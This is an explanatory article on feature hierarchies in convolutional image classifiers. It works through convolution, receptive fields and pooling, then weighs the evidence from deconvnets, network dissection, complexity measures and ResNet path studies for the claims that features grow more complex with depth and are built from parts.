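# Feature Hierarchies in Convolutional Networks and the Links Between Their Layers

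## How a convolutional classifier works, and the standard account of its layers

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, by passing them through a stack of layers, each made of many small learned filters. When used as an image classifier, it takes a photograph and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as "Samoyed" and "white wolf". These networks dominated computer vision for most of the decade after 2012. Transformers, a newer design, have since replaced them in some uses.

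The usual explanation of how convolutional classifiers work is that the early layers detect edges, the middle layers detect textures and parts of objects, and the late layers detect whole objects, with each layer building on the one below. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but training determines what each layer detects. During training, the network computes scores for a labelled photograph, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error would change with each of the network's millions of weights. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The usual explanation is therefore a hypothesis about what training produces, and testing it requires examining the inside of a trained network.

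### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. The network slides a *kernel*, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the whole image one pixel at a time. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. This operation is called convolution, which gives the networks their name.

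Here is a kernel for vertical edges, with two patches to try it on:

```
kernel            edge patch        flat patch
-1   0   1        10  10  90        90  90  90
-1   0   1        10  10  90        90  90  90
-1   0   1        10  10  90        90  90  90
```

On the edge patch, each row contributes (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 90) = 80, and the three rows make 240. On the flat patch, each row contributes −90 + 0 + 90 = 0, so the total is 0, as it is for any patch of uniform brightness. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because the left and right pixels of every row are equal. A diagonal edge with rows of 10 10 90, 10 90 90 and 90 90 90 gives 160. A "vertical-edge detector" is therefore named for the pattern that produces the largest sum, though other patterns produce smaller ones.

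If the bright side is on the left instead, the sum is −240. Most of the networks discussed here then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This filter therefore outputs zero for the reversed edge, and detecting that edge takes another filter with the signs flipped. The ReLU also makes depth useful, because without a nonlinear step between layers, any number of them would reduce to one weighted sum.

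From here on, a *neuron* is one learned filter applied at every position of the image (also called a "channel" or "feature map"), and its *activation* is the number it outputs at one position for one image. The filter uses the same weights at every position. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review for *Nature* that a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear in any other, so the network doesn't need separate weights for each position.

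A neuron in the second layer computes the same kind of sum, only over the activations of the first layer instead of over pixels, and with a separate kernel for each first-layer neuron. Written out, the activation of neuron j at position p is

```
a_j(p) = max( 0,  b_j + Σ_i Σ_d  w_ij(d) · a_i(p + d) )
```

where i runs over the neurons of the layer below, d runs over the nine positions in the kernel, w_ij(d) is the weight on neuron i at that position, and b_j is the bias, a learned constant that sets how large the sum must be before the neuron responds. With 64 neurons below, one neuron above has 64 kernels and 576 weights.

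A made-up example shows how such a neuron could detect something new. Let V be the vertical-edge neuron above and H its counterpart for horizontal edges, dark above and bright below. At the top left corner of a bright square on a dark ground, V is active just below the corner and H just to the right of it, both at 240 if the brightnesses are again 10 and 90. Suppose a second-layer neuron has a weight of 1 on V at the lower position, a weight of 1 on H at the right-hand position, zero everywhere else, and a bias of −300. At the corner it outputs 240 + 240 − 300 = 180. On a plain vertical edge with the same brightnesses, the sum is 240 − 300 = −60, so it outputs 0. The neuron therefore detects corners by combining two edge detectors, and the standard account supposes that something similar happens at each later layer. This detector is crude, because a vertical edge whose two sides differ by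 more than 100 takes V above 300, and the neuron then responds to a plain edge.

Pooling layers between some of the convolutional layers shrink the grid. Max pooling, the common kind, replaces each small block of a neuron's activations, say 2 by 2, with the largest of them. If the block holds 0, 240, 30 and 0, the output is 240, and the position of the 240 within the block is lost. LeCun and colleagues say the purpose is to detect patterns more reliably by making positions coarser, since the pieces of a pattern vary somewhat in relative position from one image to the next.

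At the top, the network computes one weighted sum per category from the last layer's activations. A function called softmax usually turns these raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, as Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) describe in their interactive teaching tool, *CNN Explainer*. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, LeCun and colleagues show a network that gave scores of 16 to "Samoyed", 5.7 to "Papillon" and 0.4 to "white wolf". They chose this example because two Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds can look nearly identical. No single weighted sum over pixels can group the two Samoyeds together and also separate the Samoyed from the wolf. The layers in between must therefore transform the image in some way, but how they do so is disputed.

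### How much of the image a neuron can respond to

The *receptive field* of a neuron at some position is the region of the input image that can affect its activation there. With 3 by 3 kernels that move one pixel at a time (a "stride" of 1), a first-layer neuron has a receptive field 3 pixels across. A second-layer neuron takes input from a 3 by 3 block of first-layer positions, whose receptive fields extend one pixel beyond the block on each side, so its own receptive field is 5 pixels across. A third-layer neuron has a receptive field 7 pixels across.

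If each layer added only two pixels to the receptive field, a network would have to be very deep to cover a photograph. Pooling also speeds up this growth. Once a pooling layer has halved the grid's width and height, neighbouring positions lie two pixels apart in the original image, so the next 3 by 3 layer adds four pixels instead of two. After another halving, it adds eight. In VGG-16, one of the networks introduced below, this growth gives the last convolutional layer a receptive field 196 pixels across, in an image 224 pixels across.

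The architecture fixes the receptive fields, so they are the same whether the weights are random or trained. This guarantees a small part of the standard account, because a neuron with a 3-pixel receptive field cannot detect a wheel that spans many pixels. It does not guarantee that neurons with large receptive fields detect whole objects. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, write that the growing receptive field "allows" the network to represent more abstract properties. "Allows" is the right word, since a neuron that could respond to a whole dog may in fact respond to a patch of green.

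### Four networks that recur

Much of the evidence comes from four network designs, nearly always trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in a thousand categories.

AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. It won that year's ImageNet competition and almost halved the error rate (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021, *Deep Learning for AI*). Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks soon after. VGG, built at Oxford in 2014, is simpler and deeper, with 3 by 3 kernels throughout and 16 or 19 layers with weights.

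Google researchers presented InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in 2014. Most of its layers apply kernels of different sizes in parallel branches and then concatenate the branches' outputs. The network has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, an online machine learning journal whose contributors set out in 2020 to examine them one by one.

ResNet, introduced by Microsoft Research in 2015, has skip connections, through which each block of layers adds its input to the result of its computation. The most common version has 50 layers. Skip connections make the idea of "the layer below" less precise, because activations from an early layer can also bypass the layers in between, so a late neuron may depend on them fairly directly.

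### Where the standard account comes from

The idea of building complex detectors out of simple ones came from neurophysiology, before convolutional networks existed. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while shining light on the animals' retinas. Cells they called simple responded to an edge or bar at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also responded best to a particular angle but tolerated shifts in place. Frye (2016) explains in *What were the fundamental findings of Hubel & Wiesel, J. Physiol. 1962?* that the paper also proposed a circuit by which the brain might construct simple cells and some complex ones from cells at earlier stages. Hubel and Wiesel inferred this circuit from the cells' responses and had not traced the wiring. The problem of relating responses to wiring arises again in artificial networks, although their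 wiring can at least be inspected.

Kunihiko Fukushima turned the scheme into a working model, the neocognitron, which he published in 1979 and tested on handwritten characters. It alternates layers of "S-cells", which do roughly what a convolution with a ReLU does, and "C-cells", which do something close to average pooling. According to Hadji and Wildes, it learned without labels by strengthening the input connections of the S-cells that responded most strongly to each new stimulus, while the connections from S-cells to C-cells stayed fixed. Yann LeCun's networks for reading handwritten digits, from the late 1980s and 1990s, kept the general layout but trained the kernels by backpropagation.

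The best-known statement of the account is in a 2015 *Nature* review by LeCun and colleagues. They write that the first layer "typically" represents edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, the third "may assemble motifs into larger combinations" corresponding to parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of those parts. People who repeat the account tend to drop the hedges. Part of the review's argument is that deep networks exploit the hierarchical structure of many natural signals, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects. Even if objects have this structure, a given network may not use it. The review also cites a biological comparison in which the activations of a network's high-level units explained half of the variance in the responses of sampled neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual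 processing. This doesn't establish that the network and the cortex compute in the same way, because different computations can produce similar responses.

Six years later, the same three researchers wrote in *Deep Learning for AI*, "We believe that deep networks excel because they exploit a particular form of compositionality", meaning that each layer combines the features of the previous one in many different ways to make more abstract ones. Others had treated this idea as settled or nearly so. Wang and colleagues teach beginners that early layers extract edges and later layers extract things like car headlights. In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) call the account "widely accepted", but contrast it with a series of studies in which texture mattered more to the networks than shape. Distill calls it the "original narrative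 of deep learning" and notes that some researchers had grown sceptical.

A three-panel picture often accompanies the standard account, showing short slanted edges, then eyes and noses, then whole faces. It very probably comes from a figure in Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, which has a matching column for faces. Their network was a generative model, which learns to assign high probability to images like those in its training set, rather than an image classifier. They trained it one layer at a time, freezing each layer before training the next. The first layer learned oriented edges from photographs of natural scenes, but only with a penalty that kept most units off most of the time. For the face column, they then trained two more layers on at most a hundred unlabelled photographs, all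 of faces.

It is not very surprising that the top layer of a network trained on faces represents faces. Lee and colleagues also trained the upper layers on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Some of the learned parts were shared between categories, others were specific to one, and the top layer was more specific than the layer beneath it. In the face-trained network, they measured how well single features distinguished faces from cars and motorbikes. The average area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. These results are good evidence about their model, but the face picture gives no evidence about what the neurons in AlexNet and ResNet do, because those networks learned all their layers together, from labels, on a thousand categories.

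### Three claims in one

The standard account consists of three claims about features. A *feature* is a property of the image that a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, responds to. The *ordering claim* is that features become more complex from early layers to late ones. The *content claim* is that individual neurons, or such combinations, represent things people have names for, like wheels or dog heads. The *composition claim* is that a later neuron detects a whole because it combines earlier neurons that detect the parts. This is a stronger claim than that later neurons depend on earlier ones, which follows from the formula above for every network, including one with random weights.

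Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made images of what activates neurons at successive depths. These bear mainly on the ordering claim, since features could grow steadily more complex without any of them matching a concept we have a word for. Similarly, a neuron that responds only to dogs would fit the content claim, but all its input might come from neurons that detect fur texture anywhere in the image rather than from head or leg detectors. The composition claim is the hardest to establish because it requires the content claim to hold for both neurons in a connection. A strong positive weight from one neuron to another shows a car built from wheels only if the first neuron actually detects wheels and the second actually detects cars.

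## Whether features become more complex with depth

The ordering claim has more evidence behind it than the other two, but it has a strict and a weak form. In the strict form, every feature in a later layer is more complex than every feature in an earlier one. In the weak form, simple features can appear in any layer but make up a smaller share of each successive one. A single plain colour detector near the end of a network is enough to refute the strict form, but it is compatible with the weak one.

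### What "more complex" can mean

A feature may be more complex because it covers more of the image, but this sense of complexity is often confused with others. For example, *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) concludes that deeper neurons are "thus sensitive to larger and more complex visual features" because receptive fields grow with depth. However, the architecture fixes only the size of the region a neuron can respond to.

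A feature may also be more complex because extracting it takes more computation. An insect's leg can be only a few pixels wide, but telling it from a twig or a scratch takes more steps than averaging a colour over the whole image.

Finally, "complex" may mean that the feature corresponds to a more abstract category. This sense is hard to apply, because "animal" is more abstract than "Samoyed", yet a network might separate animals from artefacts at an earlier layer than it separates Samoyeds from wolves. Categories would then become less abstract with depth, even as the features moved further from the pixels.

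### Projecting an activation back to pixels

The weights of a first-layer kernel apply directly to pixels, so one can simply look at the kernel as a small image. In later layers the weights apply to other neurons' activations, and there is no such image to look at. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got around this with a "deconvolutional network", or deconvnet, which runs a trained classifier's operations in reverse, from one activation down to the pixels. They applied it to a network closely modelled on AlexNet. The procedure is as follows:

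1. Run a photograph through the classifier. At each max-pooling layer, record which position in each block held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. At a pooling layer, put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros in the rest of the block.
4. Set any negative values to zero.
5. Spread each remaining value over the layer below, using the classifier's own kernels in the reverse direction.
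6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels.

The pooling block from the previous section held 0, 240, 30 and 0. The switch puts the 240 back in the second position, and the 30 is lost. If the neuron is the vertical-edge detector, step 5 then places a copy of its kernel multiplied by 240, so each row is −240, 0, 240, which appears as a dark stripe to the left of a bright one.

Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of neurons in layers 2 to 5 and projected each one's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation photographs back to pixel space. Layer 2 neurons responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 neurons responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 neurons were more class-specific, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 neurons responded to whole objects in varying poses, such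 as keyboards and dogs.

The pictures also exposed faults in the first two layers of AlexNet. The first-layer kernels picked up very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and the second-layer pictures contained artefacts from the first layer's four-pixel stride. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer kernels from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The share of validation images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. Since the pictures led to a better network, they probably reflect something real about what its layers detect.

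However, the projections need careful reading because the switches come from a particular photograph, so a projection tends to look like a piece of that photograph regardless of what the neuron detects in it. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over some images and found that activity in a top-layer neuron dropped when the square covered the region shown in the projection. This confirms which region the neuron was responding to, but is weaker evidence about what in that region it was responding to. For one neuron in layer 5, the layer of whole objects, the nine photographs that activated it most had little in common, and the projections suggested that it was responding to a texture, the grass in the background.

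A later method, feature visualization, adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible, instead of using photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports a "clear progression" from edges and textures to objects in such images. Like Zeiler and Fergus's description, this finding is based on visual judgement.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

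The most detailed inventory of early layers comes from a neuron-by-neuron study of InceptionV1 that began in 2020. The researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families by hand, using feature visualizations, photographs that activated each neuron, and the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

| Layer | Main kinds of neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters (detectors for an edge at one angle and position); colour contrast |
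| 2 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and swapped light and dark sides; colour contrast |
| 3 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer); tiny curves; corners; textures; one very small circle |
| 4 | Curves; small circles and eyes; triangles; changes from fine to coarse texture; absence of colour |
| 5 | Boundaries between objects; spirals; partings in fur; crude detectors for small heads; colour in the centre against colour around it |

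The second layer's kernels are one position wide, so the convolution combines first-layer features without enlarging the receptive field. First-layer Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, and a second-layer neuron that takes positive input from both members of a pair responds to the edge whichever side is bright. In the fifth layer, boundary detectors combine several cues, including changes of colour and texture, and are mostly insensitive to the direction of the change.

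This inventory supports the weak form of the ordering claim but counts against the strict form, because the fifth layer has head detectors alongside colour detectors that would fit in the third layer. The fifth layer also has many neurons that fit no family, some of which seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. The researchers grouped the neurons into families themselves, and had little confidence in some of the groupings.

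Later layers also contain a mixture of simple and complex features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined the later layer mixed4d using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Colour features were largely in the branch with 1 by 1 kernels, and animal parts were more common in the branch with 5 by 5 kernels. *FaCT* (2025) found both "red surface" and "baby face" in a late layer of DenseNet-121, a network in which layers also receive the outputs of much earlier layers. It found both "small animal legs" and "red dots" in an early layer.

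### Measuring the computation a feature needs

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured feature complexity numerically instead of judging it by eye. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. Each feature is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons treated as a single detector. They then tested how early in the network a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to one layer's activations, could recover each feature's value.

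The usual measure of information, Shannon's, is no help here because it ignores the effort of decoding. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph by a fixed rule destroys no information, but makes the dog in it much harder to find. Likewise, everything a network will ever compute about a photograph is already in the pixels. Fel and colleagues therefore used V-information, which counts only what a restricted family of decoders can extract. With linear probes as the family, it is the uncertainty about the feature before looking at the layer, minus the uncertainty that remains after the best probe has looked. The complexity of a feature z is

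```
K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_l I_V( layer l → z )
```

where the sum runs over the n layers tested. Suppose, to make up an example, that there are ten layers and that the information runs from 0 to 1. A feature that scores 0.9 at every layer has a complexity of 0.1. A feature that scores 0 until the last layer and 0.9 there has a complexity of 0.91.

K defines features that are readable only at the end of the network as complex, so it cannot independently show that complexity rises with depth. It is more informative about which features are simple. Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and looked at 30 of them. The simple ones included the colours of sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Trademarks, low-quality images and several features related to people were in the middle. Whiskers and insect legs were the most complex, with ears and curves also near that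 end. The high complexity of curves is surprising because InceptionV1 has curve detectors by its third layer. One possible reason is that a direction in the penultimate layer can respond to curves of many sizes and positions, which would take more computation than detecting a tiny curve in one place.

All 10,000 features come from the same late layer, so the simple ones were either carried there from earlier layers or recomputed along the way. To find out which, Fel and colleagues took the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. At each block, they compared the feature's final values with what the skip connection carried and with what the block itself computed. For simple features, the skip connections carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards, which the researchers call being "teleported" to the last layer. Complex features built up gradually through both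 routes. The comparison used a similarity score, and the researchers didn't cut any skip connections to see whether the simple features disappeared, so the results show where the information is present but only suggest which route the network depends on.

In Fel and colleagues' network, more complex features tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Zeiler and Fergus had similarly found that lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while upper layers took 40 to 50. By the end of training, the features that contributed most to the class scores in Fel and colleagues' network tended to be simple, and the most important 1% had become simpler during training. Describing the late layers as whole-object detectors therefore leaves out much of what the final decision depends on.

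The measure assumes that each layer presents a feature in as linearly readable a form as is possible by that depth. If a layer holds the feature in some other form, the probe misses it and K comes out too high. The researchers think this assumption is reasonable for a trained network but clearly false early in training.

### Classes appear late and abruptly

By contrast, networks group images by category mostly in their last layers. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) passed 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 categories through a 152-layer ResNet. At each layer, they found the 30 photographs whose activations were closest to those of a given photograph and measured what fraction shared its label. The average fraction was 0.10 at layer 142 and 0.72 at the end of the network, ten layers later. They found the same late jump in other architectures,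 including VGG and GoogLeNet.

The grouping of the photographs changes before the jump. At the input, they form two large groups, light and dark. These groups are gone by layer 34, when most photographs share the same few nearest neighbours, typically images of dots or blobs on a plain background. One such image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. At layer 97 two groups form again, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. They match the division between animals and artefacts only loosely, reaching 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After layer 142 these groups break up, first into clusters such as birds, insects and ships and then into single classes.

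In terms of categories, then, this network goes from general to specific. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) use a measure built on the same idea in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*. They sort a layer's activations into as many clusters as there are classes, then count the classes in an average cluster. A high count means the layer is general. They use the measure to decide which concepts to teach at which layers, because they think the hierarchy networks learn unaided rarely matches an explicit semantic one.

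*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, contrasts the abrupt transition with earlier work in which linear probes separated the classes steadily better from layer to layer. Both results can be right, because the layer at which the class appears depends on the measure. A probe can use only the direction in which dogs differ from cats, whereas a photograph's nearest neighbours depend on all the activations, including those for lighting and background. Doimo and colleagues add that much of the earlier work used small, simple datasets, where the change is smoother anyway.

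### Skip connections and the order of layers

All of this treats the layer number as a measure of how much processing has taken place. In a ResNet that is doubtful. Write y0 for the input to the first block, and f1 and f2 for what the first two blocks compute. Then

```
y1 = y0 + f1(y0)
y2 = y1 + f2(y1) = y0 + f1(y0) + f2( y0 + f1(y0) )
```

In a residual network, the output of the second block includes the original input unchanged. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) proposed viewing such a network as a collection of paths, each of which either goes through or skips each block. A network with n blocks has 2^n paths, most of them much shorter than the full network.

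They tested this on a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but removing one block from the ResNet made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest effect for the blocks that shrink the grid. The error rose only gradually as they swapped more blocks. They then measured how strongly paths of different lengths carried the training signal, and found that nearly all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. A network trained only on paths of about that length had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

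If each layer built new features from the previous layer's, removing or swapping layers should ruin the network's accuracy, as it does in VGG. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) also supports the shallow view. In its experiments, a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block came close to a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of weights (6.42% error, against 6.37% for the better of two ResNet versions).

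Critics objected to how the paths were counted. In the formula above, f2 acts on a sum, and because f2 is nonlinear, its output does not split into one part for each path. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) argues that the number of subnetworks grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially. In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) derive an exact expansion that they regard as confirming the collection view, but note that the paths share weights, unlike the members of a true ensemble. Their terms for pairs of blocks use a linear approximation of the later block instead of the block itself.

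Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) gave a more useful defence of the ordering claim in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. A ResNet consists of a few stages, and all the blocks in a stage work on a grid of the same size. They proposed that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the later blocks refine it, so that new kinds of feature appear only between stages. This would explain why removing a block does little harm. They also pointed out that Veit and colleagues had swapped blocks only within a stage, since the sizes have to match, so the experiment did not test the order of processing across stages. In the first three stages of a 50-layer ResNet, but not the fourth, Greff and colleagues found that a neuron's value in each block was on average close to its final value for the stage, with a spread that shrank from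 block to block.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) reported partly consistent results in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Early blocks tended to change the activations a lot, while later blocks tended to adjust them slightly. In two ResNet variants with few other layers on the main route, removing the first block made performance collapse.

This dispute doesn't undermine the claim that features become more complex with depth if the claim is about stages rather than individual layers. Two neighbouring layers in the middle of a stage may hold the same features at different degrees of refinement, so there is little reason to expect the second layer's features to be more complex. The abrupt change that Doimo and colleagues found at layer 142 of their ResNet occurs exactly where the last stage begins.

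### Whether the architecture alone produces the order

In a convolutional network, early layers have receptive fields too small to detect large objects, so the progression from simple to complex features might be mostly a side effect of the design. Vision transformers are a useful comparison because every layer can combine information from the whole image. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four vision transformers by matching the photographs that activated each neuron with words from a list of 20,000. In all four, colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last, while objects, plants and animals became the main categories in the later layers. In one model, 19 first-layer neurons were labelled "green". The number of different labels roughly doubled with depth, although in one of the models, DINOv2,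 it dipped slightly at first and then jumped in the last layer.

The order can therefore appear without restricted receptive fields. But the evidence covers fewer than half of the neurons, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those whose labels fitted better than the layer's average. A neuron that detects something without a common name is likely to be excluded or get a misleading label.

Recent measurements on ResNets also suggest that features become more complex with depth. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 and compared the resulting features with concepts that people had named. Features from the last two stages matched these concepts best, while those from the first two were mostly edges, colours and textures. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports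 that a measure of abstraction, averaged over 20 training runs, rose layer by layer in small eight-layer ResNets, though the task involved only two shapes and two colours in artificial scenes.

### An order is not a construction

Evidence from several architectures and several ways of measuring thus supports the weak form of the ordering claim. It doesn't show that each layer builds its features from those of the layer before. Pictures of a mesh in layer 3 and a dog's face in layer 4 don't show which layer 3 neurons the dog-face neuron depends on. The deconvnet uses the connections between the two layers, but it adds up the contributions of all the neurons in between, so they can't be separated in the final image. Linear probes don't show this dependence either, because a probe can read a feature from a layer even if no later layer uses it.

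## What it takes for a neuron to detect a part or an object

The composition claim holds for a pair of neurons only if both are labeled correctly. If a supposed wheel detector actually responds to any dark circle, "wheels contribute to cars" wrongly describes the weights between it and a car detector.

### What "this neuron detects wheels" asserts

A neuron that detects wheels should be active when there is a wheel in its receptive field, and for little else. A neuron can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs contain a wheel, and the neuron is active on 40 of those and on 60 others. Its recall, the share of photographs with wheels that activate it, is 40/50 = 0.8. Its precision, the share of photographs activating it that contain a wheel, is 40/100 = 0.4. Both numbers are needed to judge how well it detects wheels, since a neuron that is active on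 every photograph has a recall of 1.

The description should also hold across the neuron's whole range of activations, including weak ones, because the layer above uses them all in its weighted sums. If a neuron outputs 200 on a few wheels and 20 on thousands of plates, buttons and clock faces, its strongest activations all come from wheels, but most of its contribution to the layer above comes from the other objects.

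Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found an extreme case in AlexNet. For one unit in the first fully connected layer, 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. But these were a small share of the collection's 1,241 Monarchs, 72 of which did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. This percentage is so high partly because Monarchs are rare among the 720,000 or so photographs. A unit that caught every Monarch and responded to only a tenth of the other photographs would still be wrong 98% of the time. Even so, the neurons downstream receive the unit's responses to all those other photographs.

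Gale and colleagues measured about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers. No unit responded more strongly to every photograph of one class than to any photograph from the other classes. The best unit did so for only 8% of the photographs in its class. They concluded that the hidden layers contain no object detectors, but granted that a looser standard was possible, such as requiring that at some threshold a unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Their test compares units only with ImageNet's class labels, so a perfect wheel detector would fail it because wheels occur in many classes. The result is evidence against detectors for whole categories but doesn't show whether any units detect parts.

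### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the matching of neurons with names. Their procedure tests where in an image a neuron is active:

1. Collect images in which people have labelled things, mostly pixel by pixel. The collection that Bau and colleagues assembled covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.
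2. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
3. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
4. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
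6. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Here is a made-up neuron scored for the concept "wheel":

```
marked pixels              100
pixels labelled "wheel"     80
pixels that are both        12

IoU = 12 / (100 + 80 − 12) = 12 / 168 ≈ 0.07
```

This neuron counts as a wheel detector even though its 100 active pixels and the 80 wheel pixels have only 12 in common, and seven would have been enough.

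The cutoff is well above chance, however. If the images have 10,000 pixels in total, 100 pixels marked at random would share less than one with the wheels on average. A selective neuron can also score low. In the last layers of VGG-16, the grid is 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, and the marked regions are blurry. The fixed threshold also limits the score for common things. If sky fills 10% of all pixels, a neuron active at 0.5% of positions cannot score above 0.05, even if it is active only on sky. Passing the cutoff is therefore good evidence that a neuron's activity is related to wheels, but poor evidence that it responds to little else.

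Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a second version of the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. It marks the top 1% of positions and takes its labels from another neural network instead of people. They applied it to a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "ski resort". One neuron in the last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. Using that neuron alone to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all the others gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where 50% is chance. This is impressive because the network was never given a label for aeroplanes. But if the neuron was equally accurate on both groups, then in 1,000 photographs, one per class, it would respond to one or two aeroplanes and about 144 other things.

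Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, report higher-scoring neurons in ResNet and DenseNet, which detect buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25. Gale and colleagues examined the neuron with the highest score for "bus" in each of three other networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16. On average, all three neurons were more active on buses than on other things, but buses appeared in fewer than three quarters of the 60 photographs that activated each one most strongly. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so some photographs filed under other classes may have contained buses.

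### Parts and objects by layer

Zhou and colleagues also counted the neurons of each kind in an AlexNet trained on scenes. People wrote a short description of each neuron after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other people judged whether the description was right. The table leaves out a smaller number of neurons for materials and scenes.

| Layer | Neurons | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
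|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| 4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| 5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

Neurons shift from detecting colours to detecting objects in deeper layers, which fits the ordering claim. But there is no layer of part detectors below the object detectors, contrary to the standard account. Object neurons outnumber part neurons in every layer, and 22 of them appear in layer 2, before any part neurons appear. The most likely explanation is that many "object" neurons detect something simpler. AlexNet's first-layer kernels are 11 pixels wide, so the two object neurons in that layer can hardly be responding to objects. They may be responding to a colour that an object usually has.

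The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues comes a little closer to the expected order. In its VGG-16, the number of different parts with a matching neuron peaked at 25, two layers before the last convolutional layer. In that earlier layer, 28 kinds of object also had a matching neuron. The last convolutional layer had matching neurons for 22 parts and 51 kinds of object. The increase in objects is large, but the drop in parts is too small to be strong evidence.

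Dissection labels are less reliable than human descriptions. For the AlexNet neurons in the table, raters accepted the dissection label for 59% in layer 4 and 71% in layer 5, compared with 82% and 91% for human descriptions. Describing a link between two neurons correctly requires correct labels for both. If errors in the two layers are independent, both dissection labels would be right for about 42% of pairs (0.59 × 0.71), and both human descriptions for about 75%. The raters saw only the patches that activated each neuron most, so these figures don't measure how well the labels fit weaker activations.

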